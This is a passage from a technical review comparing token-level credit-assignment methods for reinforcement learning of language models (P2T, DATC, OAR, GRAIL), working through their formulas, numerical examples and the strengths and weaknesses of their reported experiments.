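Using the end-of-turn token removes the whole benefit of splitting. Using the zero vector, which makes the influence equal to gradient × embedding, leaves only 0.8 of the 3.2 points. Grad2Reward also uses gradient × embedding, so it might gain from a padding token too, though nobody seems to have tried it.

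The four versions share the same gradient. Expanding the estimate gives

$$g_i^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing) = g_i^\top e_i - g_i^\top e_\varnothing$$

and only the last term depends on the null token. Take a token with the embedding (0.3, 0.2) and the gradient (2, −1). Its influence is 0.4 against the zero vector. Against a padding token at (0.1, 0.5) it is 0.7, and against an end-of-turn token at (0.4, 0.1) it is −0.3. The first two agree that the token helped, and the third says that it hurt.

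Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by how neutral each null token is. The end-of-turn token signals that a response is complete, which affects what the PRM scores, so inserting it mid-step adds information instead of removing it. The padding token also marks the boundaries between documents in the Qwen models' training data, but it almost never occurs inside a solution. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean are artificial inputs that were absent from the PRM's training, so the estimate may be less reliable for them.

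The first part of this explanation is plausible, but the part about artificial inputs needs qualifying. P2T takes the gradient at the real text and never feeds the null token to the PRM, so an unfamiliar vector can't disturb the gradient. It can only make the exact influence, which P2T estimates, less meaningful or harder to approximate. Measuring the exact influences for all four null tokens would separate these two possibilities, but Wu and colleagues don't report doing so. The ranking also comes from single runs, though the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst choices is harder to explain by chance than the 1.2-point gap for the sign.

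### The choice of reward model

P2T's results depend on the PRM at least as much as on how the scores are split. The average was 53.8 with ReasonFlux-PRM, 52.4 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and 50.0 with Skywork's PRM. The last figure is below the 50.6 that ReasonFlux-PRM's step scores achieved without splitting. For the policy that reads images, P2T scored 57.5 with VisualPRM and 55.3 with MM-PRM. The MM-PRM result is only 0.4 above plain GRPO.

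Wu and colleagues conclude that better PRMs give better token rewards. That may be true, but a better PRM also gives better step scores, and they didn't test the other PRMs without splitting those scores among tokens. The Skywork result could mean that its step scores are poor, that its gradients are poor, or both. Zou and colleagues found that ReasonFlux-PRM helps even when it contributes only one number per answer. Adding its score to the usual reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four benchmarks by 3.8 points.

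### Why open-ended answers are harder

Every benchmark in these experiments has answers that a program can check, and every P2T run used a PRM trained to score reasoning steps. Medical replies have neither answers that a program can check nor a PRM trained to score their steps.

ReasonFlux-PRM learned to score reasoning steps from three signals: the step's similarity to the final response, GPT-4o's rating of its soundness, and how well it follows from the previous step. Suppose a policy reasons its way to giving all 780 mEq of bicarbonate at once and then recommends that. The reasoning matches the response and each step follows from the last, so only GPT-4o's rating could lower the score for the dangerous reasoning. Zou and colleagues built the model for fields with well-structured logic, such as mathematics and science, and say that more open-ended tasks may need different criteria.

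Scoring from left to right also works poorly for many rubric criteria. A paragraph that recommends a dose may be fine if a warning follows and incomplete if none does, but the PRM scores the paragraph without the text that follows. If the answer never gives the warning, the omission isn't in any particular step.

In mathematics, checking the final answer also limits the harm a bad PRM can do, because GRPO's advantage still reflects whether the solution was correct. If a judge also supplies the outcome reward, both parts of the advantage can be wrong for the same sentence. Wu and colleagues recommend a smaller $\alpha$ when the PRM is less reliable, but this would also shrink any benefit from the splitting.

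A developer without a PRM could treat the whole answer as a single step and use an ordinary reward model. But then every token gets the same baseline, so this setup can't provide the 2.6-point gain that came from telling good steps from bad ones. The bonuses also become tiny, adding up to 0.1% of the baselines in a 500-token answer. That may be why P2T scored about the same as GRPO when Hu and colleagues ran it on open-ended instructions.

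## How DATC matches the reward gradient to the policy's update

Grad2Reward and P2T estimate how much a token changes a score compared with a reference input, such as a zero vector or a padding token. Training instead makes a token more or less likely, and any probability the token gains has to come from the other tokens the policy might have written. Hu and colleagues therefore object that a token can matter a lot to the score even though making it more likely would not raise the score.

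Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question reads "Give 150 mEq slowly", but the policy would usually have written "over four hours" instead of "slowly". "Over four hours" is more precise and scores higher, so making "slowly" more likely would mostly replace a better ending with a worse one, even though "slowly" may well score better than a blank. DATC tries to detect this by combining the reward model's gradient with the probabilities of all the tokens the policy could have written.

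### From the reward model's input to the policy's output

As before, $g_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of token $t$ in the finished answer. DATC multiplies this gradient by the reward model's embedding $E_b$ of every token $b$ in the vocabulary:

$$s_t(b) = g_t^\top E_b$$

We call $s_t(b)$ the slope of candidate $b$. The difference between two candidates' slopes estimates how the score would change if one token replaced the other. The slope of the token actually in the answer is gradient × embedding.

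DATC then has to connect the slopes to the policy. At each position, the policy gives every candidate token a number, its *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_t(b)$. The policy samples one token, $y_t$, and the reward model reads only that token. Sampling has no useful derivative, so backpropagation from the score can't reach the logits.

DATC repairs the chain with a *straight-through surrogate*, which uses the real token to compute the score and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The reward model's input is

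$$\tilde e_t = \bar E_t + \text{sg}(e_t - \bar E_t), \qquad \bar E_t = \sum_b p_t(b) E_b$$

Here $\bar E_t$ is the average embedding of all candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that differentiation treats the expression in brackets as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of $\bar E_t$ cancel, so the reward model scores the real answer. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the first copy, which depends smoothly on the logits.

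Differentiating through the softmax gives the effect of each logit on the score:

$$q_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \, p_t(b) \, \big(s_t(b) - \bar s_t\big)$$

$\bar s_t$ is the probability-weighted average slope, and $\sigma$ is the number GRPO divides the group's rewards by. Raising a candidate's logit helps if its slope is above average.

GRPO doesn't move the logits in that direction, though. When it makes the sampled token likelier, it moves them along

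$$k_t(b) = \mathbf{1}[b = y_t] - p_t(b)$$

The first term is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. The sampled token's logit therefore goes up, and every other logit goes down in proportion to its token's probability. DATC's credit for the position is the inner product of the two directions:

$$d_t = \sum_b q_t(b) \, k_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \Big[ p_t(y_t)\big(s_t(y_t) - \bar s_t\big) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2 \big(s_t(b) - \bar s_t\big) \Big]$$

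$d_t$ estimates how fast the score would rise if training made the sampled token more likely. If the answer has a negative advantage $\hat A$, training makes the token less likely, so the predicted benefit of the update is proportional to $\hat A d_t$.

### Three candidate words

Suppose the policy has written "Give 150 mEq" and has three candidates for the next word, with $\sigma = 1$. For simplicity, the slopes are the same whichever word it writes.

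| | "over" | "slowly" | "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope minus the average of 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Effect of the logit, $q_t$ | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| Credit if the policy wrote this word | 0.204 | −0.276 | −0.396 |

If the policy wrote "slowly", GRPO's direction is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and the credit is 0.36 × (−0.6) − 0.12 × 0.7 − 0.24 × (−0.1) = −0.276. To check this, we take a step of 0.1 in that direction. The probabilities become about (0.573, 0.326, 0.100), and the average slope falls from 0.400 to 0.372. This is almost exactly the predicted drop of 0.1 × 0.276 = 0.0276.

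Adding 3 to every slope makes them 4, 3 and 1. Gradient × embedding for "slowly" then rises from 0 to 3, which looks like a strong contribution, but the credit is still −0.276 because the average slope also rises by 3. P2T's results depended heavily on which null token was used as the reference input. DATC doesn't need a null token because it compares each token with the policy's own average.

### Little credit where the policy is certain

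The credit shrinks quickly as the policy becomes more certain. The next table shows this with the same slopes and increasing probability on "over".

| Probabilities | Credit for "over" | Credit for "slowly" | Credit for "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.204 | −0.276 | −0.396 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.082 | −0.084 |
| 0.996, 0.003, 0.001 | 0.00004 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

For the most likely word, the credit falls roughly with the square of the probability left for the other words. This makes sense for routine words, since training can hardly make them more likely. Input attribution has no such limit, so it can still give a large share of the reward to a word that the policy was almost certain to write.

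A mistake also gets almost no credit, positive or negative, when the policy assigns it a very high probability. If the policy gives "780" a 99.6% probability after "Give", DATC won't single out that number for an extra penalty, however much it lowers the reward model's score. GRPO's own update is also weak there, so a method that only reweights GRPO's updates could do little to correct the mistake.

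### From credits to weights

DATC first standardises the credits within each answer, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then turns the standardised credits $\hat d_t$ into weights for the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$w_t = T \, \frac{\exp(\hat A \hat d_t / \tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\hat A \hat d_s / \tau)}, \qquad \tilde A_t = \hat A \, w_t$$

The weights average 1, so the new advantages $\tilde A_t$ have the same mean as GRPO's single advantage. The tokens with the highest credits get the most encouragement in a good answer, while those with the lowest credits get the most discouragement in a bad one.

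The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1, and DATC raises it until every weight is between $1/\lambda$ and the cap $\lambda$. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 4, so the weights stay between 0.25 and 4. Line breaks and the token that ends the answer always have a weight of 1.

To see the effect, imagine an answer of three tokens whose credits are those in the first example.

| Credit | 0.204 | −0.276 | −0.396 |
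|---|---|---|---|
| New advantages if GRPO's is +1 | +2.36 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| New advantages if GRPO's is −1 | −0.25 | −1.12 | −1.63 |

All tokens in an answer have advantages of the same sign. In answer A, whose advantage was +0.39, even the tokens that recommend the whole 780 mEq would have an advantage of at least +0.10.

Each answer has only one temperature, so capping the weight of one token with an extreme gradient can make the rest of the answer's weights nearly equal. Suppose one token in a 500-token answer has a credit ten standard deviations above the mean, and the answer's advantage is 1. The temperature has to rise to about 7 to bring that token's weight down to 4, and a token one standard deviation above the mean then gets a weight of only about 1.1.

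Hu and colleagues derive the softmax by maximising the predicted gain in the score minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. They prove that the predicted gain with the resulting weights is never lower than with GRPO's equal weights. The proof assumes that the score is linear and that training can move the logits at each position independently, so experiments are needed to show whether DATC helps in practice.

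### Results in four settings

Hu and colleagues trained each policy on 2,000 general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, with eight answers per instruction. A frozen reward model from Skywork scored the answers. The policies came from two model families, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training started from either a base model that had been briefly trained on example answers or the official instruction-tuned model.

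The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from a fixed reference model. Arena-Hard gives extra weight to clear wins and losses. The MT-Bench score is an average rating from 1 to 10. For DATC, the table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Setting | Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
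|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 |
| | DATC | 49.57 ± 1.12 | 39.31 ± 1.79 | 7.99 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | GRPO | 72.80 | 73.60 | 8.36 |
| | DATC | 73.66 ± 1.59 | 74.86 ± 1.43 | 8.41 ± 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | GRPO | 9.73 | 2.83 | 5.61 |
| | DATC | 12.58 ± 0.85 | 5.10 ± 0.48 | 5.78 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 21.61 | 8.41 | 7.13 |
| | DATC | 27.08 ± 1.25 | 9.35 ± 0.63 | 7.45 ± 0.05 |

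DATC was ahead in every comparison, but its gains varied widely. With Qwen3-14B-Base, it gained 12 points on AlpacaEval and 11 on Arena-Hard. With Qwen3-14B-Instruct, it gained 0.9 and 1.3 points, both smaller than the standard deviation between DATC's runs.

In that last setting, DATC still clearly raised the score from the training reward model, from 13.75 to 14.43 with a standard deviation of 0.09, but the other judges' results barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Base shows a milder version of this pattern. Its reward-model score rose from 4.55 to 11.80, the largest increase of the four, while its AlpacaEval result rose by less than 3 points.

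Hu and colleagues report a standard deviation only for DATC, and they don't say whether GRPO's scores in the table come from one run or several. If GRPO had a single run and varied as much as DATC, the AlpacaEval gain for Qwen3-14B-Base would be about nine times the standard deviation of the difference. The Arena-Hard gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be only 1.3 times the standard deviation of its difference, so it could be due to chance.

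Longer answers don't explain DATC's gains for the base models. Near the end of training, the Llama base policy's answers averaged 498 tokens with DATC and 605 with GRPO, and the Qwen base policy's answers were also shorter with DATC. Qwen3-14B-Instruct's answers were longer with DATC, which makes its small gains even less convincing.

Human evaluators also preferred DATC. For each of 120 new instructions, seven people chose the best of four anonymous answers, one from each method's version of Qwen3-14B-Base. DATC's answer got the most votes on 78 instructions, GRPO's on 20, P2T's on 18 and RED's on 4. This is better evidence than Grad2Reward's, which came entirely from model graders. The evaluators were proficient in English but not necessarily experts in the subjects, so they may have missed factual mistakes that an expert, such as a doctor, would notice.

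DATC increased total GPU time by 5.7 to 9.1%. DATC needs one backward pass through the reward model per answer, while Grad2Reward needs one for every criterion that an answer meets. All runs stopped after 250 updates, so the experiments don't show whether GRPO would catch up with longer training.

### Shuffled weights and missing directions

On Qwen3-14B-Base, Hu and colleagues also tested two rival methods and modified versions of DATC. One version is the shuffled-weight control that Grad2Reward and P2T lack. It computes DATC's weights as usual, then assigns them to random positions in the same answer.

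| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 |
| DATC, cap of 4 | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 |
| DATC, cap of 2 | 41.49 | 34.49 | 7.77 |
| DATC, cap of 8 | 45.96 | 37.63 | 7.98 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 |
| DATC, no direction | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 |

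Shuffling the weights lowered the AlpacaEval score by 17 points, to below GRPO's, so the benefit can't come merely from the weights being uneven. Misplaced weights seem to do some harm, probably because they add noise to the updates.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found the same order in *GAW-PO* with DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They give a token in the rejected answer a smaller penalty weight when discouraging it would interfere with learning the preferred answer. Averaged over 11 benchmarks and three runs, the policy scored 47.8 with these weights, 45.7 when every rejected token had the same average weight, and 44.5 with random weights.

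More than half of the 2.1-point gap between gradient-based and equal weights comes from one programming test, HumanEval+. The random weights were also more uneven, ranging from 0 to 1, while the formula keeps the gradient-based ones between 0.27 and 0.73. DATC's control is cleaner because shuffling leaves the set of weights unchanged.

Even so, DATC's weights depend on both the reward model's gradient and how certain the policy was at each position, and shuffling breaks both connections. Training might improve just because DATC treats uncertain positions differently. Replacing only the reward model's gradient with a random vector would separate the two effects. Credits would still vanish where the policy is certain, but they would contain no information about quality.

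The version without direction is harder to interpret. The credit is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Hu and colleagues removed the cosine, so the result is never negative and is close to zero for words the policy was almost certain to write.

They then multiplied this number by the advantage, as in full DATC. Routine words therefore got the smallest weights in good answers and the largest in bad ones. GRPO's updates to the probabilities of such words roughly cancel, because the words appear in both good and bad answers. This version discouraged them more strongly than it encouraged them, so training probably made the policy avoid ordinary words it had been right to use.

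That would explain why the policy ended up far worse than before reinforcement learning. The collapse shows that this particular replacement is harmful, but it makes the angle's contribution to DATC look larger than it is. A fairer version would give the largest weights to the same tokens in good and bad answers.

### How fair was the rerun of P2T and RED?

This experiment is the only one that compares DATC with P2T and RED on open-ended instructions. The appendix lists the training settings that all the methods shared, but for P2T and RED it gives little more than the signal each one uses. It doesn't include their formulas or their own settings, or report any attempt to tune them.

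P2T can't have run in its original form, because it needs a score for every step of a solution and the Skywork model scores the whole answer. Wu and colleagues also add the full token reward to GRPO's advantage by default, which suits small step scores. Here the average score after GRPO training was about 11, while an advantage is usually between −2 and 2. Adding 11 to the advantage would encourage every token of even the worst answer in a group.

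P2T finished within about a point of GRPO on all three tests, so the rerun probably rescaled the scores or gave them a much smaller weight. We can't tell which version of P2T the rerun used, but Hu and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' conference paper, not the later revision.

The version probably made little difference. Without scores for single steps, P2T's bonuses are tiny in both versions, so it is almost the same as GRPO. The result is a good reason not to use P2T with an ordinary reward model, but it doesn't apply to P2T with a process reward model in mathematics.

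RED's poor result is even weaker evidence. RED rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score for the text so far. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed RED for PPO and RLOO. Adapting it to GRPO requires deciding whether to add up the later token rewards and how to normalise them, and the appendix doesn't explain either choice.

In its own tests, RED did better than the methods it modified. With LLaMA-7B on a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with PPO to the starting model 59.5% of the time with RED and 33.5% without it. With RLOO, which like GRPO has no second network, RED raised the figure from 36.0% to 42.0%. This modest gain doesn't guarantee one under GRPO, but it makes a fall from 37 to 13 on AlpacaEval surprising.

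RED has a setting that mixes its token rewards with the ordinary single reward. At 0, only the ordinary reward remains, so RED with GRPO is the same as GRPO. Any search that included 0 should have found a version about as good as GRPO. Li and colleagues say that finding the best value can take several experiments, and the rerun's low score suggests that nobody ran them.

DATC, by contrast, was tuned over three caps, and the best scored 8 points higher than the worst on AlpacaEval. All three caps beat GRPO, so DATC's lead over GRPO doesn't depend on which one is used, but its lead over RED may depend a lot on it. The comparison didn't include Grad2Reward.

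### What the linear estimate leaves out

DATC computes its slopes from the gradient at the answer the policy wrote, without running the reward model on the alternatives. When it compares "slowly" with "over", it assumes the score changes linearly between their embeddings, but the real score may curve a good deal.

The estimate also keeps the rest of the answer fixed. If the answer contains "over four hours", replacing "over" with "slowly" gives the nonsensical "slowly four hours", whereas the policy would have continued differently after "slowly". DATC's credit therefore leaves out a token's effect on what the policy writes next, which can be the main reason an early token matters.

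One of the printed examples shows why this is a problem. An answer about the Amazon's wildlife lists the region's rainfall under the heading "Tap water", and DATC gives "water" a high weight, which strongly discourages that word. But the mistake starts with "Tap". Making "water" less likely after "Tap" teaches the policy to follow "Tap" with a different word, but does less to stop it from writing "Tap".

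Hu and colleagues checked the assumption that the logits move independently. In a real policy, all positions share the same parameters, so an update at one position changes the probabilities at others. For each of 100 batches of answers, they made one DATC update and one GRPO update from the same starting point, then estimated the difference in reward from the actual parameter changes.

DATC had the larger estimated gain in all 100 batches. The correlation between the simple prediction and this estimate was 0.62, so the shortcut seems reasonable. But both numbers rely on the same straight-through gradient, so the check can't reveal errors in it. A more direct test would be to sample new answers after each update and score them with the reward model.

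DATC also requires the policy and the reward model to have the same vocabulary, because each of the policy's probabilities has to match one row of the reward model's embedding table. This rules out many pairs of models, as well as any reward model available only through a service that returns scores. DATC could in principle work with rubrics by using the frozen copy of the policy that Grad2Reward uses as a judge, since that copy has the same vocabulary. It would then need a backward pass for each criterion, and the overhead would probably be well above 9%.

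## How OAR and GRAIL use the model's own final answer as the target

Grad2Reward, P2T and DATC take gradients through a neural network that scores the answer, but in mathematics the scorer is often a program. Nudging a token's embedding doesn't change the text that the program reads, so the reward has no useful gradient.

We could still change a token, let the policy rewrite the rest and see whether the reward changes, but doing this for every token would take far too much compute during training. OAR (January 2026) and GRAIL (June 2026) instead measure how each token affects the policy's own prediction of its final answer. That prediction is a set of probabilities, so it has a gradient.

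Suppose the bicarbonate question asked only for the full requirement, so the answer key is 780. A policy writes "65 × 40 = 2,500. 0.3 × 2,500 = 750. The answer is 750." The first product should be 2,600, so a good method should put most of the blame on "2,500".

### Masking one token at a time

OAR comes in two versions. The first replaces one token of the reasoning with a padding token, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and runs the policy again. The token's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's prediction of the final answer before and after:

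$$I_t = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P^{(t)}(v)}$$

$P(v)$ is the original probability of answer token $v$, and $P^{(t)}(v)$ is its probability with token $t$ masked. If the policy gives 750 a probability of 0.9 and 780 a probability of 0.1, and masking changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.23. If masking changes them only to 0.89 and 0.11, the score is 0.0005.

Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that masking a token can't change the probability of a correct answer by more than $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, which is 0.016 for a score of 0.0005. A token with a very low score therefore can't have much effect on the reward, as long as the rest of the text stays the same. A high score doesn't guarantee a large effect, because masking may only have moved probability from one wrong answer to another. The score also has no sign, so a token that pushed the policy towards 780 can score as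 highly as one that pushed it towards 750.

Keeping the rest of the text the same is a serious limitation. If we mask the first "2,500", the text still contains "= 750", and the policy can copy its answer from there. The token that caused the mistake may therefore get a low score, while the token that repeats the result gets a high one.

### The gradient version

Masking takes one run of the policy per token. The second version of OAR replaces these runs with a single backward pass. It adds a little random noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens and computes the KL divergence between the predictions with and without noise. It then takes the gradient $g_t$ of this divergence with respect to each embedding $e_t$, and uses the size of gradient × embedding as the score:

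$$I_t = |g_t^\top e_t|$$

The noise is necessary because without it the two predictions would be identical. The divergence would be at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is also zero.

However, the scores depend on the random noise. When only two answers are plausible and the noise is small, this does little harm, because the noise multiplies every token's score by about the same factor. The ranking stays the same as if we had taken the gradient of the log-odds between the two answers. With three or more plausible answers, different noise can produce a different ranking, and an important token can get a low score by chance. Averaging over several draws would reduce this problem but need more backward passes.

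### Reweighting without changing the total

Both versions take the logarithm of one plus each score and rescale the results so that the lowest in the answer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled score $\hat I_t$ then determines a provisional weight:

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat I_t / \tau & \text{if } \hat I_t < \tau \\ 1 + \beta \, \dfrac{\hat I_t - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } \hat I_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

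Tokens below the threshold $\tau$ get a weight under 1, and tokens above it get up to $1 + \beta$. OAR then rescales the weights to average 1 and multiplies GRPO's advantage by each token's weight. The table shows this for a four-token answer, with $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$, the values used in the main experiments.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
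| Provisional weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 2.32 |

The final weights add up to 4, as they would under GRPO. This keeps the total advantage the same, but updates can still change the policy by different amounts. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to tokens where the policy was uncertain. Its updates changed the policy's predictions up to 2.3 times as much as equal weights did, although the parameters moved no further.

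The threshold matters a great deal. Li and colleagues varied it for the gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Threshold | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, for comparison | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| 0 (only boosts tokens) | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| 0.7 | 89.8 | 74.2 |
| 1 (only suppresses tokens) | 85.2 | 70.1 |

Three of the four thresholds did worse than GRPO. A threshold of 0 did worst, and training became unstable. This is surprising because that threshold gives the mildest reweighting in the table. Its provisional weights run from 1 to 3, so no token gets more than three times the weight of another.

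One possible explanation is that this run left out the final rescaling, which would have made every update larger. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, saw something similar with attention-based weights and no rescaling. Multiplying the advantage of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5 raised the average score from 37.1 to 39.4, but multiplying it by 3 lowered the score to 29.7.

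### The token-swap test

Li and colleagues also checked whether OAR gives high scores to the tokens that matter, which none of the experiments on Grad2Reward, P2T or DATC did directly. They took a correct solution, replaced one token with the policy's second most likely token at that position, and had the policy generate the rest, always using the most likely token. They counted the original token as pivotal if the new final answer was wrong. Unlike masking, this test includes a token's effect on the text that follows.

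They did this for 500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the tokens by score, and measured *recall*, the fraction of the pivotal tokens that were among the top-ranked ones. A random ranking would find about 20% of the pivotal tokens in its top 20%. Masking had the highest recall at every cutoff, and the gradient version came second. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was about the next token, had much lower recall. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state the values.

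The test comes from *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used a stricter version in which the second and third choices both have to fail. With Qwen2.5-7B, 7.7% of tokens were pivotal. The pivotal tokens had an average entropy of 0.196, against 0.211 for the others, which helps explain why entropy did so badly.

More than 80% of these pivotal tokens were numbers, so a rule that ranks numbers first might also have high recall, without needing a gradient. Li and colleagues don't include such a rule in their comparison, so we can't tell how much information their scores provide beyond which tokens are numbers.

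Pivotal tokens seem worth training on. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions, it averaged 59.2% over 11 benchmarks if they trained on only the pivotal tokens and 52.8% if they trained on all tokens. Training on only the numbers, all of them, gave a result in between.

Training can have little to improve even at a pivotal token. Zhao and colleagues define the *forking value* of a position as the variance in the chance of success across the tokens the policy might choose there. Suppose the policy is 99.9% sure of the "7" in 780, and any other digit would make the answer wrong. The forking value is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. If the policy instead chooses between two approaches with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the first works, the forking value is 0.24. Both tokens are pivotal in the swap test, but training can improve the second choice far more. A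 method with perfect recall of pivotal tokens could therefore still produce poor training weights.

### A gain of about two points

Li and colleagues trained three policies with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
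| OAR, gradient | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, masking | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The averages for the two 7B policies combine eight scores. Five measure the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and three measure the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. On the single-attempt scores alone, Qwen2.5-7B averages 49.8 with GRPO, 51.6 with the gradient version and 51.9 with masking, so the gains over GRPO are slightly smaller than in the full averages.

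Random weights did about as well as equal ones, which suggests that uneven weights don't help by themselves. But the random weights came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so they were spread differently from OAR's. Shuffling OAR's weights, as Hu and colleagues did with DATC's, would have been a closer comparison.

The gradient version beats the entropy method by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, even though its recall was much higher. This may be partly because the entropy method adds a bonus to the advantage instead of multiplying it, so the two methods differ in more than how they choose tokens.

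The gradient version took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO, and masking took 4.2 times as long, or 18.7 times without running the masked copies in parallel. These figures cover the policy updates but not the time spent generating answers, so the slowdown of the whole training run should be smaller. The time masking takes would rise quickly with longer answers, though, because an answer ten times as long needs ten times as many runs, each on ten times as much text. The extra half point on Qwen2.5-7B hardly seems to justify the extra time.

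### GRAIL's score

GRAIL needs no noise because it starts from a different quantity, the negative log-likelihood of the final answer that the policy wrote:

$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of positions inside the answer box. GRAIL takes the gradient of $L_{\text{ans}}$ with respect to each token's embedding, multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and uses the length of the result as the token's score:

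$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\|_2$$

Gradient × embedding would add up the coordinates instead. For an embedding of (0.3, 0.2) and a gradient of (2, −3), the products are 0.6 and −0.6. Their sum is 0, but the vector they form has length 0.85. GRAIL can therefore give a high score to a token whose estimated effect on the answer is zero, and its scores don't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

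The likelihood of one answer also contains less information than OAR's full prediction. If masking a token moves probability from the answer 780 to the answer 760, the likelihood of 750 stays the same. When Li and colleagues used the likelihood as the target for masking, it had the lowest recall of the three targets they tried. The policy trained with it scored 77.3% on MATH-500, compared with 78.4% for the target they chose, a difference of five or six problems out of 500.

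Pala and colleagues found that a few tokens had raw scores several orders of magnitude above the rest. GRAIL therefore takes the logarithm of each score before turning it into a weight:

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5 \, \frac{\log(s_t + \epsilon) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms within the answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, a token with 100 times the raw score of another gets a weight only 1.5 higher. GRAIL limits the weights to between 0.5 and 5, then multiplies the advantage by them. Unlike OAR, it doesn't rescale them afterwards to keep the total fixed.

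Pala and colleagues set some of the weights by hand:

- Tokens inside the answer box get the maximum weight of 5. Their own scores are often low, since the last answer token can't affect the likelihood of any earlier one.
- The marker that opens the box gets a weight of 1. It scores highly just because it is next to the answer, and a higher weight would reward formatting.
- Everything after the answer gets a weight of 1, including the token that ends the text. These tokens can't affect the answer, and lower weights might make the policy less certain about when to stop.

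### Better results from wrong answers

Pala and colleagues trained five policies for 200 steps each and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. GRAIL's average score was 2.6 to 4.3 points higher than GRPO's, with a mean gain of 3.6. They also tried applying the weights only to correct answers or only to wrong ones, using the ordinary GRPO advantage for the rest. The next table includes their rerun of OAR's gradient version.

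| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| GRAIL, correct answers only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| GRAIL, wrong answers only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| GRAIL, all answers | 58.15 | 58.79 |
| OAR, gradient | 57.39 | 55.75 |

The main results for these two policies come from the version that reweights only wrong answers. Reweighting all answers gives gains over GRPO of 3.0 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 for Qwen3-8B, instead of 3.7 and 4.3. Choosing the best of three versions on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain exaggerates it.

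The benchmarks are also small. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B improved from 36.7% to 47.8%, which is 43 correct answers out of 90 instead of 33. This benchmark accounts for over 40% of Qwen3-8B's average gain. Pala and colleagues report a *p*-value of about one in 80 million for the overall improvement, but their test treats the 30 combinations of policy and benchmark as independent, although these come from only five pairs of training runs. If GRAIL made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five pairs favouring it.

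Still, another method showed a similar difference between correct and wrong answers. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) adjusts the advantages of individual steps in answers to medical questions with images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adjusting only wrong answers scored 26.79, while two versions that adjusted all answers scored 25.55 and 25.00. The paper's explanation is that reweighting a correct solution disrupts reasoning that already works.

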